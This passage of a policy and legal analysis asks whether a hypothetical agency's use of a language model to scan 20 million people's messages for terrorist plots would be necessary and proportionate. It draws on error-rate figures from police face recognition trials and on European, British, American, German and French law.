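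Liberty (2016), a British civil liberties group, had told the review that the government's published case studies were vague and fell far short of demonstrating necessity. It later complained that the review's terms of reference apparently no longer included testing strict necessity. Anderson stressed that he had examined only the operational case for the powers, including whether other methods could have worked as well. His findings are good evidence that bulk interception is useful, but he did not rule on whether it is strictly necessary.

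Anderson also found that the agencies had made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception succeeded or failed. Managers told him that if one search did not work, analysts tried others until one did. He had the impression that the agencies thought the value of bulk interception was too obvious to need measuring. An agency can count its mistakes without publishing them, so secrecy does not explain this gap. Without the count, even a reviewer with security clearance can see which plots analysts stopped but not how many innocent people they examined.

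The agencies' other reply is that their tools have improved. According to The Register (2015), Anderson reported that automated data mining was less useful than human analysis, and GCHQ staff were running several thousand queries a day on communications data. Language models interpret text far better than the software of 2015, so his comparison is out of date. The six cases are also out of date, and do not show how well a language model would do the job. An agency that makes this argument has to produce results from the newer tools.

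### What face recognition figures can and cannot prove

Police forces publish more about errors than intelligence agencies do, and some report very low error rates. The Metropolitan Police in London reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force made 962 arrests through live face recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. In a 2026 statement, it reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year. If the invented model had a false positive rate of 0.0003%, it would flag about 60 innocent people, and three in four of its flags would be correct.

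There are two reasons to doubt that a message reader could do so well. A face recognition camera looks for particular people, so an officer can often settle an alert within minutes by checking someone's identity. It is much harder to establish whether a person is planning an attack. The base rate is also higher for cameras. In a five-month trial that ended in October 2026, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and got 292 alerts, of which nine were wrong. That is about one correct alert per 4,900 faces, while the invented agency is looking for one person in 100,000.

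The Australian figures also show why the choice of measure matters. Police divided the number of wrong alerts by the number of faces and reported an error rate of 0.00065%. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) points out that 3.08% of the alerts were wrong. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the risk to a passer-by, and an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the second. Civil Liberties Australia disputed the police's method, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026).

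A low error rate does not show that a system is useful. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reported that by September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without making any arrests directly from face recognition. Its false alert rate was lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but the pilot had failed as a way of catching people.

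Arrest totals need a comparison too. The Metropolitan Police credited cameras in Croydon, south London, with a 10.5% fall in crime over six months, according to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*. The force compared crime in the area with the same months a year earlier. Crime might have fallen anyway, so a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras would be better evidence.

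Overall figures can also hide unequal errors. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 report involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalances were not statistically significant. Whether they were significant depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 18 times, and less often if the share were smaller.

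The human check can fail as well. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on facial recognition searches that compare a suspect's picture with stored images. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. An analyst could also treat a language model's flag as more than a lead, particularly if a fluent written explanation comes with it.

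### What an assessor should ask for

Before approving a system like the invented one, a judge or commissioner should ask the agency for:

- **A range for the base rate.** The agency should explain how many plotters it expects and what happens to precision if the real number is ten times lower.
- **A false positive rate for each person searched.** The agency should measure it on ordinary messages like those it will search, in each of the main languages. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 innocent people and not one wrong flag. Holding their messages is itself an interference, so the agency may need volunteers or data it already holds lawfully.
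- **A detection rate from plots that the model did not train on.** There will be few of these. If the model catches 45 of 50 past plotters, its true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. It may be lower still for plotters who know about the system and change how they write.
- **A comparison with current methods.** The agency should show what the model finds that analysts would miss when they search with specific leads.
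- **The threshold and the staff to match it.** An agency with 2,000 analyst hours to spare cannot properly check 20,180 flags.

After deployment, the agency can use the logs of analysts' decisions to measure how often the flags were wrong. It should break these errors down by language and ethnic background where it lawfully can. It should also count the plots that the model flagged before there was any other lead. The six British outlines do not include that count, which would directly address Duroy and Scheinin's objection.

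Missed plotters are harder to count. Reading the messages of a random sample of unflagged people would help, but it would intrude on thousands more innocent people and probably find no plotters, because they are so rare. The agency can instead check whether the model had flagged people whose plots came to light in other ways. It can also test its analysts with made-up cases that have known answers.

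The independent supervisor should see these results early and agree in advance what would count as failure. By the invented agency's own estimates, 500 flags chosen at random should include four or five plotters, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 90. Checking them would take 250 analyst hours. If the analysts found no plotters, the agency would have strong evidence, before opening the messages of the other 19,680 flagged people, that its estimates were wrong.

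## Comparing less intrusive alternatives

Even if the invented agency's model does find 180 of the 200 plotters, the search could fail the necessity test if a less intrusive method would also work. Lawyers call this comparison the least-intrusive-means test. Janjeva and colleagues report an argument that it protects rights better than the final weighing of benefit against harm, because comparing options makes officials aware of alternatives they might otherwise never consider.

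### Running the comparison

*Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017) is a practical checklist for EU lawmakers from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

The agency starts by naming its aim, and it can rig the comparison through how it words that aim. Almost any measure serves an aim as broad as "to protect national security". If the aim is "to search 20 million people's messages for signs of an attack", no alternative can achieve it, because it already includes the method. A usable aim would be to identify people who are planning attacks early enough to stop them.

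The evidence must also fit the aim. In 2011 the EDPS criticised the European Commission's case for collecting airline passenger records. The Commission had cited the rate for all crime, 14,000 per 100,000 people, to justify a measure against terrorism and serious cross-border crime.

The list of alternatives comes next and should start with powers the agency already has. The hypothetical agency could rely on informants and tip-offs, get warrants against named suspects, search intercepted data for a known address, run the same model on fewer people, or combine these options. Someone outside the project should be able to add to the list, because advance assessments may reinforce the assumptions behind a policy instead of challenging them, according to a warning cited by Janjeva and colleagues.

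The agency then compares what each option achieves and how intrusive it is. As rules of thumb, the EDPS treats covering part of a population as less intrusive than covering all of it, a short measure as less intrusive than a long one, and using one type of data as generally less intrusive than using several. The EDPS leaves cost savings for the final weighing, so the agency can't dismiss an alternative at this step just because it needs more staff.

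### Searching only the contacts of known suspects

The agency has no suspects for these plots, but the police probably have names from earlier terrorism cases. Suppose that 10,000 people are one contact away from someone on that list, meaning that they have exchanged messages with that person directly, and that 100 of the 200 plotters are among them. The agency runs the same model, with the same error rates, on this group alone:

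| | Everyone | Contacts only |
|---|---|---|
| People whose messages the model reads | 20 million | 10,000 |
| Plotters found | 180 | 90 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 20,000 | About 10 |
| Flags that are right | 1 in 112 | 9 in 10 |
| Analyst hours, at half an hour per flag | 10,090 | 50 |

Flags among the contacts are much more reliable because one in 100 contacts is a plotter, compared with one in 100,000 people in the whole population. Extending the search to everyone else finds another 90 plotters but flags about 19,990 more innocent people, so only one in 223 of the additional flags is correct.

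These results depend on assumptions that the agency would have to check. It could look at past plots to see how many plotters had been in touch with a known suspect. If only 40 of the 200 were in the group, the contact search would find 36. The false positive rate might also be higher, since relatives and friends of suspects may talk about the same people and events as the plotters do. At a rate of 1%, the model would flag 99 innocent people, and slightly fewer than half of its flags would be right.

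The contact search also concentrates the intrusion on a small share of the population. These people may come disproportionately from a few communities, and some will be a suspect's lawyer, doctor or mother. Most of them have done nothing suspicious, so the search would not meet the standard of individual suspicion in *Zakharov*. It is much closer to what the EU Court of Justice allowed in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), where the court said that a state could order companies to keep the phone and internet records of a group whose data was "likely to reveal a link, at least an indirect one" with serious crime.

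### How effective does the alternative have to be?

The contact search is far less intrusive overall but finds half as many plotters. Whether that rules out the full search depends on how effective an alternative has to be, and courts and scholars have used several wordings:

| What the alternative must do | Where the wording comes from | Result for the full search |
|---|---|---|
| Work equally well | The usual academic version, and *Shvidler* read literally | It passes, because 90 is fewer than 180 |
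| Work comparably well | The EDPS | It probably passes, because half is hardly comparable |
| Avoid "unacceptably compromising" the aim | Lord Reed in *Bank Mellat* | Open: someone must decide whether missing 90 more plotters is acceptable |
| Still contribute effectively to the aim | The EU Court of Justice in *Schecke* (2010) | It fails, because finding 90 plotters is an effective contribution |

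*Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities* (De Hert, 2024) gives the academic version of the test as "no less restrictive but equally effective alternative", and argues that judges apply it much more loosely than scholars suggest. The EU Court of Justice has also varied its wording. In a 2003 case about publishing public employees' salaries, it asked whether a narrower disclosure would work "equally effectively". In *Schecke*, which concerned publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients, alternatives only had to "still contribute effectively". It would be a stretch to assume that the Court would apply this looser standard to counter-terrorism.

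The equal-effectiveness wording can reasonably be defended. If a less intrusive alternative would find fewer plotters, the final weighing can consider that loss of security separately, which makes it clear that the state is giving up some security for more privacy. But this works only if a judge actually does the weighing. In the Strasbourg cases on bulk interception, the judges largely left it to the state, so a search that passes the necessity step might never face a serious test.

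Under the equal-effectiveness wording, the full search would also pass if it found just one more plotter than the contact search. The *Schecke* wording, by contrast, is too strict, since an alternative that found five plotters could rule out a search that found 180. Lord Reed's wording is the most sensible of the four because it requires someone to say how much loss of effectiveness is acceptable and why, though this makes the step overlap with the final weighing.

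Combining measures could narrow the gap. The contact search would take about 10,000 fewer analyst hours than the full search. Analysts could spend those hours investigating the 90 plotters' own associates, following up tip-offs and applying for warrants. If that work found another 60 or 70 plotters, the agency would struggle to argue that only the full search was effective. Duroy and Scheinin point out that the SURVEILLE project found targeted surveillance based on existing suspicion much more useful than mass surveillance. That makes the combination plausible, but the agency would have to test it.

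### What the Strasbourg Court requires in practice

In two 2012 judgments, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights appeared to adopt a strict version of the test. *Nada v. Switzerland* concerned a man living in a small Italian enclave surrounded by Switzerland, which would not let him cross its territory because his name was on a UN terrorism list. The Court held that for a measure to be proportionate, the possibility of a less damaging alternative that achieves the same aim "must be ruled out" (paragraph 183). In *Mouvement Raëlien Suisse v. Switzerland*, about a religious group's poster campaign, it said authorities must choose the means that cause "the least possible prejudice" to rights (paragraph 75).

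The Court has not applied these statements consistently. *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers* (Lavrysen, 2018) distinguishes a substantive version of the test, under which the state must adopt the less restrictive measure, from a procedural version, under which it need only consider doing so. In *Gülbahar Özer and Yusuf Özer v. Turkey* (2018), the Court stated the substantive version but applied the procedural one. Turkish security forces had killed the applicants' children, and the authorities buried the bodies at night without the parents present. The parents had suggested another city for the burial, but the authorities refused without giving them reasons. The Court found a breach of Article 8 because the authorities had not properly considered any alternatives.

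Judge Lemmens agreed with the result but objected to the strict wording. He wrote that, taken literally, it would leave a government only one lawful choice in any situation and so remove its margin of appreciation. He thought failing to adopt a less restrictive measure should be one factor among others. In this case, failing even to consider one was enough for a violation because the treatment of the parents was so egregious.

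The procedural version is also difficult to apply, because courts must decide what counts as considering an alternative. Another 2018 case concerned a Hungarian police ban on a trade union's demonstration beside the road to Budapest airport. Most of the judges found that the police had not considered other arrangements, but three disagreed, saying that the police had offered another location. Lavrysen warns that judges give up their role if they check only that officials formally considered alternatives, but that the test is procedural only in name if judges look closely at the merits.

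Strasbourg Observers (2013) noted that the European Court of Human Rights rarely considers less intrusive alternatives as a separate step and usually treats them as one factor in the final balance. The Court's eight criteria for bulk interception don't require it to compare the system with any alternative.

The hypothetical agency is therefore unlikely to lose in Strasbourg just because the contact search exists. It would be more likely to lose if it had never considered the contact search, or had rejected it without giving reasons. Those who authorise the surveillance are best placed to demand those reasons, because they can see the figures before the agency reads anything.

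### Changing the design

An agency can also make a system less intrusive without replacing it. The EDPS applies the strict necessity test to each aspect of a measure, so a search might be necessary while its retention period is not. The main options are:

- Narrower data. The agency could leave out some types of message or search a few weeks instead of several years. It might search records of who contacted whom before reading any content, though those records can be very revealing too.
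- Searching at the source. The messages stay with the companies that carry them, and only matches reach the agency. This avoids a huge central store, but the model still reads everybody's messages. Janjeva and colleagues found doubts about whether the technology, which can need a lot of computing power, was practical when they wrote in 2023.
- Synthetic training data. Staff could train the model on made-up messages instead of real ones from old cases, which would spare former suspects and their families. The risk is that the model learns to recognise what staff imagine a plotter would write.
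- A higher threshold. The model flags a message only when the signs are stronger, so it makes fewer mistakes and misses more plotters.
- Fast deletion. The agency destroys messages that the model doesn't flag within minutes or hours, and so cannot go back to them if a new lead appears.

Some of these changes reduce effectiveness little or not at all. If a model trained on synthetic messages finds as many plotters in testing as one trained on real messages, even the equal-effectiveness wording requires the agency to use it. That wording does little to limit the size of a search, but it rules out intrusion that adds nothing to effectiveness.

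Raising the threshold is harder to judge. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.001% and the detection rate to 60%. A search of everyone would then find 120 plotters and wrongly flag about 200 people. That is more plotters than the contact search finds, and far fewer people wrongly flagged than in the original search. But the model still reads 20 million people's messages. Whether the contact search is less intrusive than the higher-threshold search depends largely on how seriously a court takes machine reading when no analyst sees the result.

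### The Turing Institute's questions

Janjeva and colleagues' framework, which they wrote for the Alan Turing Institute, helps British agencies and their overseers compare options in a consistent way. It has six groups of questions. Here is one from each group, applied to the search of all 20 million people:

| Group | Question, in short | What the invented agency would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
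| Datasets | Could the agency use less data? | Yes: the contact search covers 2,000 times fewer people |
| Results | Is this a step change in the scale of results? | Yes: analysts could not search this many people themselves |
| Human inspection | Can people realistically check the results? | Only if about six analysts spend a year on it |
| Tool design | How long will the model work before it needs retraining? | Unknown, because plotters may change how they write |
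| Data management | Do the deletion rules cover training data and older models? | The agency must decide before training, not afterwards |
| Timelines and resources | How urgent and serious is the harm? | Very serious, but the agency has no date for any attack |

The last question matters because officials accept more errors in an emergency. Analysts generally consider missing a real threat the worst mistake, and they tend to tolerate more false alarms under pressure. A specific warning about an attack next week could justify a wide search that would be excessive in a long-term investigation. The invented agency has no such warning, and its six analysts would need a year to check the flags, so it can't easily justify a wide search as urgent.

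Janjeva and colleagues describe the framework's questions as guidelines, and answering them doesn't produce a verdict. Their interviewees, especially the lawyers, were wary of turning proportionality into a score. One feared that mathematics would create "false confidence" in the cases where detail matters most. There is no agreed way to weigh missing a plotter against wrongly flagging a teacher, and the framework doesn't propose one. It also includes little about how much privacy people expect, which its creators think agencies should study through regular surveys.

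That leaves much to the judgment of the person filling in the answers. Two officials could agree on every figure in the table above and still disagree about whether to run the search. The framework also can't make an unlawful system lawful. Janjeva and colleagues note that a tribunal warned in 2023, in a case against MI5, that describing a breach as a risk does not excuse it.

### Is AI itself the less intrusive option?

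Agencies can plausibly argue that AI makes surveillance less intrusive because people read fewer private messages. This argument works well in some cases. Suppose the police have a warrant for one suspect's phone, which holds 40,000 messages. Without software, an officer might read them all, including those from the suspect's mother. If a model picks out the 400 relevant messages, the officer doesn't have to read hers, and the police collect no extra data.

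For the invented agency, the argument depends on an unrealistic comparison. If 20 million people each send 50 messages a day and an analyst needs five seconds per message, reading them all would take more than 170,000 analysts working eight-hour days. No agency would do this, so without the model most of these messages would go unread.

One of Janjeva's interviewees, a law enforcement lawyer, suggested that an agency should not give a computer any task that it would forbid a person to do. It makes sense to ask whether a computer would do a task less intrusively only if the task passes that test. Murray similarly distinguishes AI that continues what officials could already do from AI that gives them a new power. He thinks a state can cite savings in the first case, because the money may help it protect other rights, but not in the second, because there is no fair comparison.

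Critics also argue that cheaper analysis leads agencies to analyse more. Duroy and Scheinin observe that digital processing of everyone's information is now almost free, so an agency no longer has to begin with a suspect. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models on foreign intelligence data erodes the rules that protect Americans. The *Texas Law Review* note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* estimates that American agencies have used AI tools in Section 702 surveillance for several years, and describes a rapid recent increase.

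Greater use of AI doesn't prove greater intrusion, since an agency might be using it to sort the same material faster. To check its own system, an agency could count how many people's messages software interprets and how many people's messages analysts open, before and after it introduces the model. If software goes from interpreting thousands of people's messages to millions, the agency can't call the system less intrusive just because analysts open fewer people's messages. The invented system does badly on both measures, and it would lead analysts to open the messages of 20,000 innocent people whom they would otherwise have left alone.

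### The American order on signals intelligence

The United States has had its own version of the test since 2022, when President Biden's *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (Executive Order 14086) set new rules for intercepting communications. The order requires agencies to consider everyone's privacy, including that of foreigners abroad. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, interception must be necessary and proportionate to an approved intelligence priority.

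According to a summary by LegisTrack, a civil liberties official must assess priorities before the Director of National Intelligence proposes them to the president. Agencies should also consider less intrusive alternatives and tailor what they collect as closely as feasible. They may collect in bulk only when targeted collection cannot obtain the information they need.

If the order applied to the invented agency, the outcome would depend on how the agency described the information it needs. Targeted collection can identify 90 of the 200 plotters. If the agency says it needs all 200 names, targeted collection falls short and the agency can argue for bulk collection. If it says it needs enough information to disrupt the main networks behind the plots, the contact search may be sufficient. The order uses much the same vocabulary as European law and leaves the same question open.

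Biden issued the order in response to *Schrems II* (2020), in which the EU Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to American companies, partly because US law allowed disproportionate surveillance of it. The order supports that arrangement's replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. It also created the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the Justice Department that can make binding decisions on complaints about surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, assessed the order in *New Executive Order on Signals Intelligence a Meaningful but Insufficient Step Forward*.

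The order has survived the change of president, and the framework based on it was still in force in July 2026. In September 2025, staff at the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the intelligence agencies had properly implemented the order, according to MLex's *PCLOB staff finds US implemented proper intelligence policies* (2025). But the safeguards look less secure since *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), in which the US Supreme Court allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The European privacy group noyb argued that the ruling's reasoning also undermines the review court's independence, and urged the European Commission to begin ending the framework. Legal experts quoted in Insights Association's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is Still Working Despite SCOTUS Ruling* replied that separate legal protections support the court.

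Philippe Latombe, a French politician, has challenged the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and his case is on appeal to the EU Court of Justice. PYMNTS, a financial news site, reported that a hearing was unlikely before late 2026. Critics object that the framework's review court depends on an executive order instead of a statute, so a later president could abolish both the court and the duty to consider less intrusive alternatives without Congress's approval.

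## Weighing the benefit against the intrusion

A search that does more harm than good is unlawful, even if no less intrusive method could replace it. The agency in the hypothetical case may have a clear legal basis and a working model, and may have shown that nothing less intrusive would find as many plotters. It must still show that finding them justifies the search's effects on everyone else.

For this last step, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*, its guide to the Covenant's article on protest, calls for "a value assessment" that weighs the nature and impact of the interference against the resulting benefit (paragraph 40). If the harm outweighs the benefit, the restriction is disproportionate and the state may not impose it.

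The Committee places the burden of proof on the authorities (paragraph 36), so an agency that cannot say roughly what its search will achieve has shown no benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

### What counts as a benefit

The benefit to weigh is how much the agency's use of AI improves national security, not the whole value of national security. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the face recognition case from Wales, the Court of Appeal quoted an earlier Supreme Court formula under which the importance of an objective counts only "to the extent that the measure would contribute to its achievement". Preventing bombings is extremely important, but that importance does not help justify a search that prevents none. For the same reason, the agency cannot count plotters it would have caught anyway.

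The benefit also depends on how serious the threat is and how soon it could occur. An urgent threat to life can justify more intrusion on bystanders than a vague possibility of an attack in some future year, which leaves the agency time to try other methods.

Duroy and Scheinin distrust talk of trading liberty for security, for three reasons. The people who feel safer are often not the people who lose liberty, since minorities and non-citizens usually bear most of the burden. Drastic measures may reassure the public without making an attack any less likely. The new powers can also become a threat themselves if a government turns them on its opponents. They accept that some trade-offs are permissible, but object to weighing security against liberty in the abstract, without establishing what a particular measure does and to whom.

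### What counts as harm

The harm depends first on what the agency learns. A government lawyer interviewed by Janjeva and colleagues thought that automated processing of private medical records would be more intrusive than automated processing of the electoral register, regardless of the analysis performed. Private messages are closer to medical records, and a language model can draw conclusions from them that nobody wrote down.

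People's expectations of privacy matter too. Someone may accept cameras on a busy high street but not in a place of worship. Some interviewees thought that these expectations might gradually shift as algorithms became part of daily life. This makes expectations a poor measure on their own, because each new system would seem less intrusive than the last as people got used to the others.

The consequences of a flag can be worse than the reading. An analyst may clear most people in half an hour, but a few may face questioning, a refused visa or an arrest. Janjeva and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a method's proportionality without considering what may follow, including action by other organisations. If the invented agency passes its flags to the border police, its proportionality assessment has to include what the border police do with them.

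Surveillance can also discourage protest. The UN Human Rights Committee treats messages between participants before a demonstration as part of the protected activity (paragraph 33), and warns that face recognition can violate people's privacy even in a public crowd (paragraph 62). Silkie Carlo, one of the claimants in the London face recognition case, has avoided protests and public events where the police used the technology, according to Page. A model that reads 20 million people's messages would read those of every protest organiser, journalist and source. This harm is hard to measure because it consists of marches people don't join and tips they don't send.

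### Does a small intrusion grow with the number of people?

The balance may look very different depending on whether the court counts the harm to one person or to everyone. In *Bridges*, the software scanned Edward Bridges in a Cardiff street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. The lower court found a fair balance. The police had used the cameras openly, for a limited time, to look for particular people. The first operation led to two arrests, and the second identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The software discarded Bridges's data almost at once, and no officer saw it.

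Bridges's lawyers argued on appeal that the proportionality test should also count the effect on everyone else the cameras had scanned. The Court of Appeal disagreed because Bridges had complained only about what the police did to him (paragraph 142). The judges also thought that the effect on each of the others was as negligible as the effect on him, and that adding these effects together did not give them more weight because it was "not a question of simple multiplication" (paragraph 143).

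There is a respectable argument for judging intrusion person by person instead of adding it up across everyone affected. Rights belong to individuals, and if no individual has a serious complaint, it is hard to see whose rights the state has violated. Adding up intrusions would also produce odd results, since a camera in a busy station might count as a worse intrusion than a microphone in one person's bedroom.

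But the judges applied the principle only to the harm, which they counted for a single man, while they counted the benefit of the arrests for the whole community. If the benefit were also divided among everyone the cameras scanned, each person's share would be tiny as well. A fair comparison should use either totals for both or one person's share for both.

Critics also think the individual is the wrong unit for assessing this kind of surveillance. Janjeva and colleagues report the argument that such systems place whole groups under surveillance, so an intrusion that is negligible for each person may be disproportionate in total. They describe the question as still open. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already gives some weight to the number of people affected, because it singles out bulk personal datasets for particular consideration. Most people in such datasets are of no interest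 to the agencies.

The argument for counting intrusions cumulatively is strongest for harms that people suffer together. One person staying away hardly affects a march, but thousands staying away can prevent it. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that cumulative effects can count against protesters, such as the combined impact of regular night-time demonstrations on people living nearby (paragraph 54). By the same reasoning, the combined effect of repeated small intrusions on protesters should count too.

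The judges in *Bridges* said that in a challenge to a general policy or legislation, it may well be appropriate to weigh the impact on every person affected (paragraph 140). The 2026 London case challenged a general policy, but the claimants did not contest its proportionality, so the High Court had no reason to consider the point. It did reject the argument that live face recognition had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*.

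The hypothetical agency could therefore cite *Bridges* for the people whose messages its model scans but does not flag, provided that it deletes those messages quickly, but not for the 20,000 innocent people whose messages analysts open. Each of those intrusions is serious, so counting all of them does not mean multiplying a negligible harm.

### Germany: more powerful analysis needs a graver threat

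German judges have gone further and made how strong the justification must be depend on how the system works. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) summarises a judgment of 16 February 2023 on two state laws that let the police link separate databases and search them together to prevent serious crime. Police in Hesse had done so thousands of times a year on a platform called hessenDATA, while police in Hamburg had not yet used the power.

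The court accepted that the laws had a legitimate purpose, were suitable for it, and were necessary, since no less intrusive method could produce the same intelligence "equally effectively". Both laws still failed, because they allowed too much intrusion for too little reason. Defenders of the equal-effectiveness test say that the final weighing will catch excessive measures, as it did in this case.

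The judges found that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police put into it. It can also be a separate and more serious interference than the original collection, because combining the records can produce something close to a full profile of a person. The intrusion is greater when the analysis yields broader and deeper knowledge, when errors and discrimination are more likely, and when officers cannot easily retrace how the software made a connection. The court matched the justification to the severity:

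| What the analysis can do | What it must protect | What must trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Produce far-reaching new knowledge about people | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | An identifiable danger |
| Intrude less, because the law narrows the data and the methods | Interests of at least considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
| Intrude less, because the law narrows the data and the methods | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly something short of an identifiable danger |
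| Reveal only what officers could realistically find more slowly by hand, or only dangerous places | The purposes allowed by the ordinary rules on reusing police data | Those ordinary rules may be enough |

An identifiable danger means that known facts already point to a particular threat. The Hesse police said they ran an analysis only after a crime, or a suspected crime, that made similar ones likely. The judges held that this was not enough for powers this broad. The laws did not limit the amount of data or the methods, and they did not separate people with some connection to crime from people with none. They also allowed self-learning systems to predict who might be dangerous.

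The court judged the laws by what they permitted, so the state could not defend them by pointing out that software for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. That matters more now that language models can search and connect unsorted text. The court declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep using its own until September 2023 at the latest, on condition that each analysis had written reasons and used no data from telephone surveillance, undercover officers or similarly intrusive methods.

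The judgment covers police powers, and a court might give a foreign intelligence service more discretion. Under the police standard, the hypothetical search would clearly fall in the first row of the table, because it draws far-reaching conclusions from the messages of people with no connection to crime and is not triggered by an identifiable danger.

### France: from connection records to web addresses

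France has had a similar argument about a technique that its intelligence law calls the "algorithm", in which software searches connection data for "weak signals" of terrorism or foreign interference. According to a text by opponents of extending the technique, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the data must not identify people or include the content of what they wrote or read.

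In 2025 the government tried to extend the technique to organised crime and to let the software process full web addresses. A site's name may show only that someone visited a health website, whereas the full address can show which illness they read about. The Constitutional Council struck the provision down on 12 June 2025. Two Green MPs, Amirshahi and Regol (2025), welcomed the decision in their statement *Loi Narcotrafic* and regarded the provision as a serious harm to privacy. According to *Amendement n°CL21*, by Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, the Council struck it down because the processing of the data was "general and undifferentiated".

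The government tried again in April 2026. According to a committee report by the Sénat (2026), the upper house, an article in a military planning bill would let the software use full web addresses again and add organised crime to the threats it covers. Opponents wrote in a text on the Assemblée nationale website that one of the new criteria would allow the software to use an address if there were serious reasons to think it led to material used for the threats in question. They thought this left far too much room. The criterion also applies to the page rather than the reader, and a journalist researching extremists would visit many of the same addresses as the extremists.

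MPs rejected an amendment by Iordanoff and his colleagues that would have deleted part of the new wording. The Constitutional Council ruled on the bill on 6 August 2026, and the president signed the French Parliament's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) ten days later. The 2025 decision may therefore no longer define the limits on French agencies, though its objection to undifferentiated processing applies even more strongly to a model that processes the messages themselves.

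### Putting numbers on the weighing

Some researchers have tried to make the weighing depend less on a judge's instinct. In the EU-funded SURVEILLE project, experts from several disciplines rated how usable surveillance technologies were in specific situations and how far they intruded on rights. Duroy and Scheinin report that in 2015 mass surveillance scored medium at best for usability and was extremely intrusive. The project concluded that mass surveillance either breached the core of privacy or was at least disproportionate. The European Parliament praised the method in October 2015. The Paris attacks happened two weeks later, and the EU then proposed a new counter-terrorism law without a human rights assessment.

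A technology panel that advises Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who supervises the agencies' surveillance, held a conference on privacy metrics in 2018 and published a paper on measuring intrusion in 2021. Janjeva and colleagues drew on that work for their own framework.

The usual objection to weighing a person's rights against a public goal is that the two have no common unit. The judges in *Bridges* took a similar view when they called the balance an exercise in judgement, not mathematics. Numbers can also mislead. If an agency multiplies the harm of an attack by its probability, a large enough imagined disaster, however unlikely, will justify almost anything. The German requirement of an identifiable danger prevents this because a guess about a catastrophe doesn't satisfy it.

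Janjeva and colleagues reply that proportionality has never needed exact figures, and that people can assign rough weights without pretending to be precise. Judges already do so. The Court of Appeal ranked the intrusion on Bridges by calling it negligible, and the German court's scheme is a ranking without numbers.

A rough ranking is enough to settle some cases. If one method is both more useful and less intrusive than another, nobody has to decide how much privacy a life is worth to choose between them. When neither method is better on both counts, figures at least make the choice explicit. In the invented case, analysts would open the messages of about 111 innocent people for every plotter the model finds. An official who must sign a document containing that figure will find it harder to avoid deciding whether it is acceptable than one who signs a paragraph about "striking the right balance".

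The scores depend on the judgment of the people who assign them. A panel of engineers and security officials may rate a wrong flag as a minor inconvenience, while someone who has lost a visa because of one would not. Metrics therefore work better as a check on an official's reasoning than as a replacement for it.

### Two verdicts on the invented search

Whether the invented search is proportionate depends on what the agency knows when it starts. In one case, an informant with a good record warns that ten people will bomb a railway station in a particular city within ten days. The agency has no names, so it wants to run the model once on the past month's messages of the city's 500,000 residents. In the other case, the agency has no warning and wants to search all 20 million people's messages every month. Weighing either search this way assumes that the law allows it and that reading messages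 this widely does not breach the essence of privacy, which Duroy and Scheinin would dispute.

| | One city, with a warning | Everyone, every month |
|---|---|---|
| People whose messages the model reads | 500,000, once | 20 million, 12 times a year |
| What the agency may infer | Links to one plot | Anything that might suggest any plot |
| Effect on protest and journalism | Limited, if the agency deletes the messages within days | Lasting, since organisers and sources could never assume privacy |
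| Innocent people flagged | About 500, or 5 with a higher threshold | About 20,000 in each run |
| Threat | A bombing, with a place and a deadline | Unknown plots, with no date |

With the warning, the search is proportionate. At the original settings, the model would flag nine of the ten bombers and about 500 innocent people. Analysts would need about 255 hours to check them, so ten analysts working 12-hour days could finish in just over two days. A higher threshold would work better. If it cut the detection rate to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.001%, the model would flag six bombers and about five innocent people, and the agency may need to find only one member of the group to stop the plot.

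Analysts under pressure tend to set a low threshold for flagging messages and accept more false alarms. The agency should instead start with a high threshold and lower it only if the first run finds nothing, which could happen if the whole group writes in code. A high threshold produces few flags, so a judge could check the grounds for each one before analysts open the file. The agency should also delete the unflagged messages when the danger passes, and get fresh approval before using them for anything else.

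The verdict depends heavily on how specific the warning is. An agency can almost always say that someone might attack somewhere soon, so if the informant had said only that, the agency would have had no reason to choose this city or this month.

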